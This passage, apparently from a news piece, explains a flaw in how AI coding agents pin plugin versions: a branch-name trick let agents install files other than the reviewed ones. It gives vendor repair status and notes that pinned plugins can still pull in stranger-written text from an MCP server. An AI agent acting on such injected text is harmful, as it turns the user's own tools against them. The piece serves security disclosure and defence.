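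AIR, which sells a vetted marketplace for plugins, says the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable. That figure needs some caution, because AIR also notes that GitHub rejects branch names that look like hashes, so the branch-name trick worked only for plugins hosted elsewhere. GitHub's rule didn't protect Gemini CLI, though.

The repair is one line of code that compares the installed version with the pinned one and stops if they differ. Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their agents by the time Constantin wrote on 21 September. Microsoft had not yet fixed Copilot, and Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

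With the repair, a pin proves that the agent has installed the files a reviewer approved. It doesn't cover text that those files fetch later. Red Hat (2026) points out that a plugin's skill may call a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server, though the user agreed only to the installation. The plugin's files can still match their hash when that server returns text a stranger has just written.
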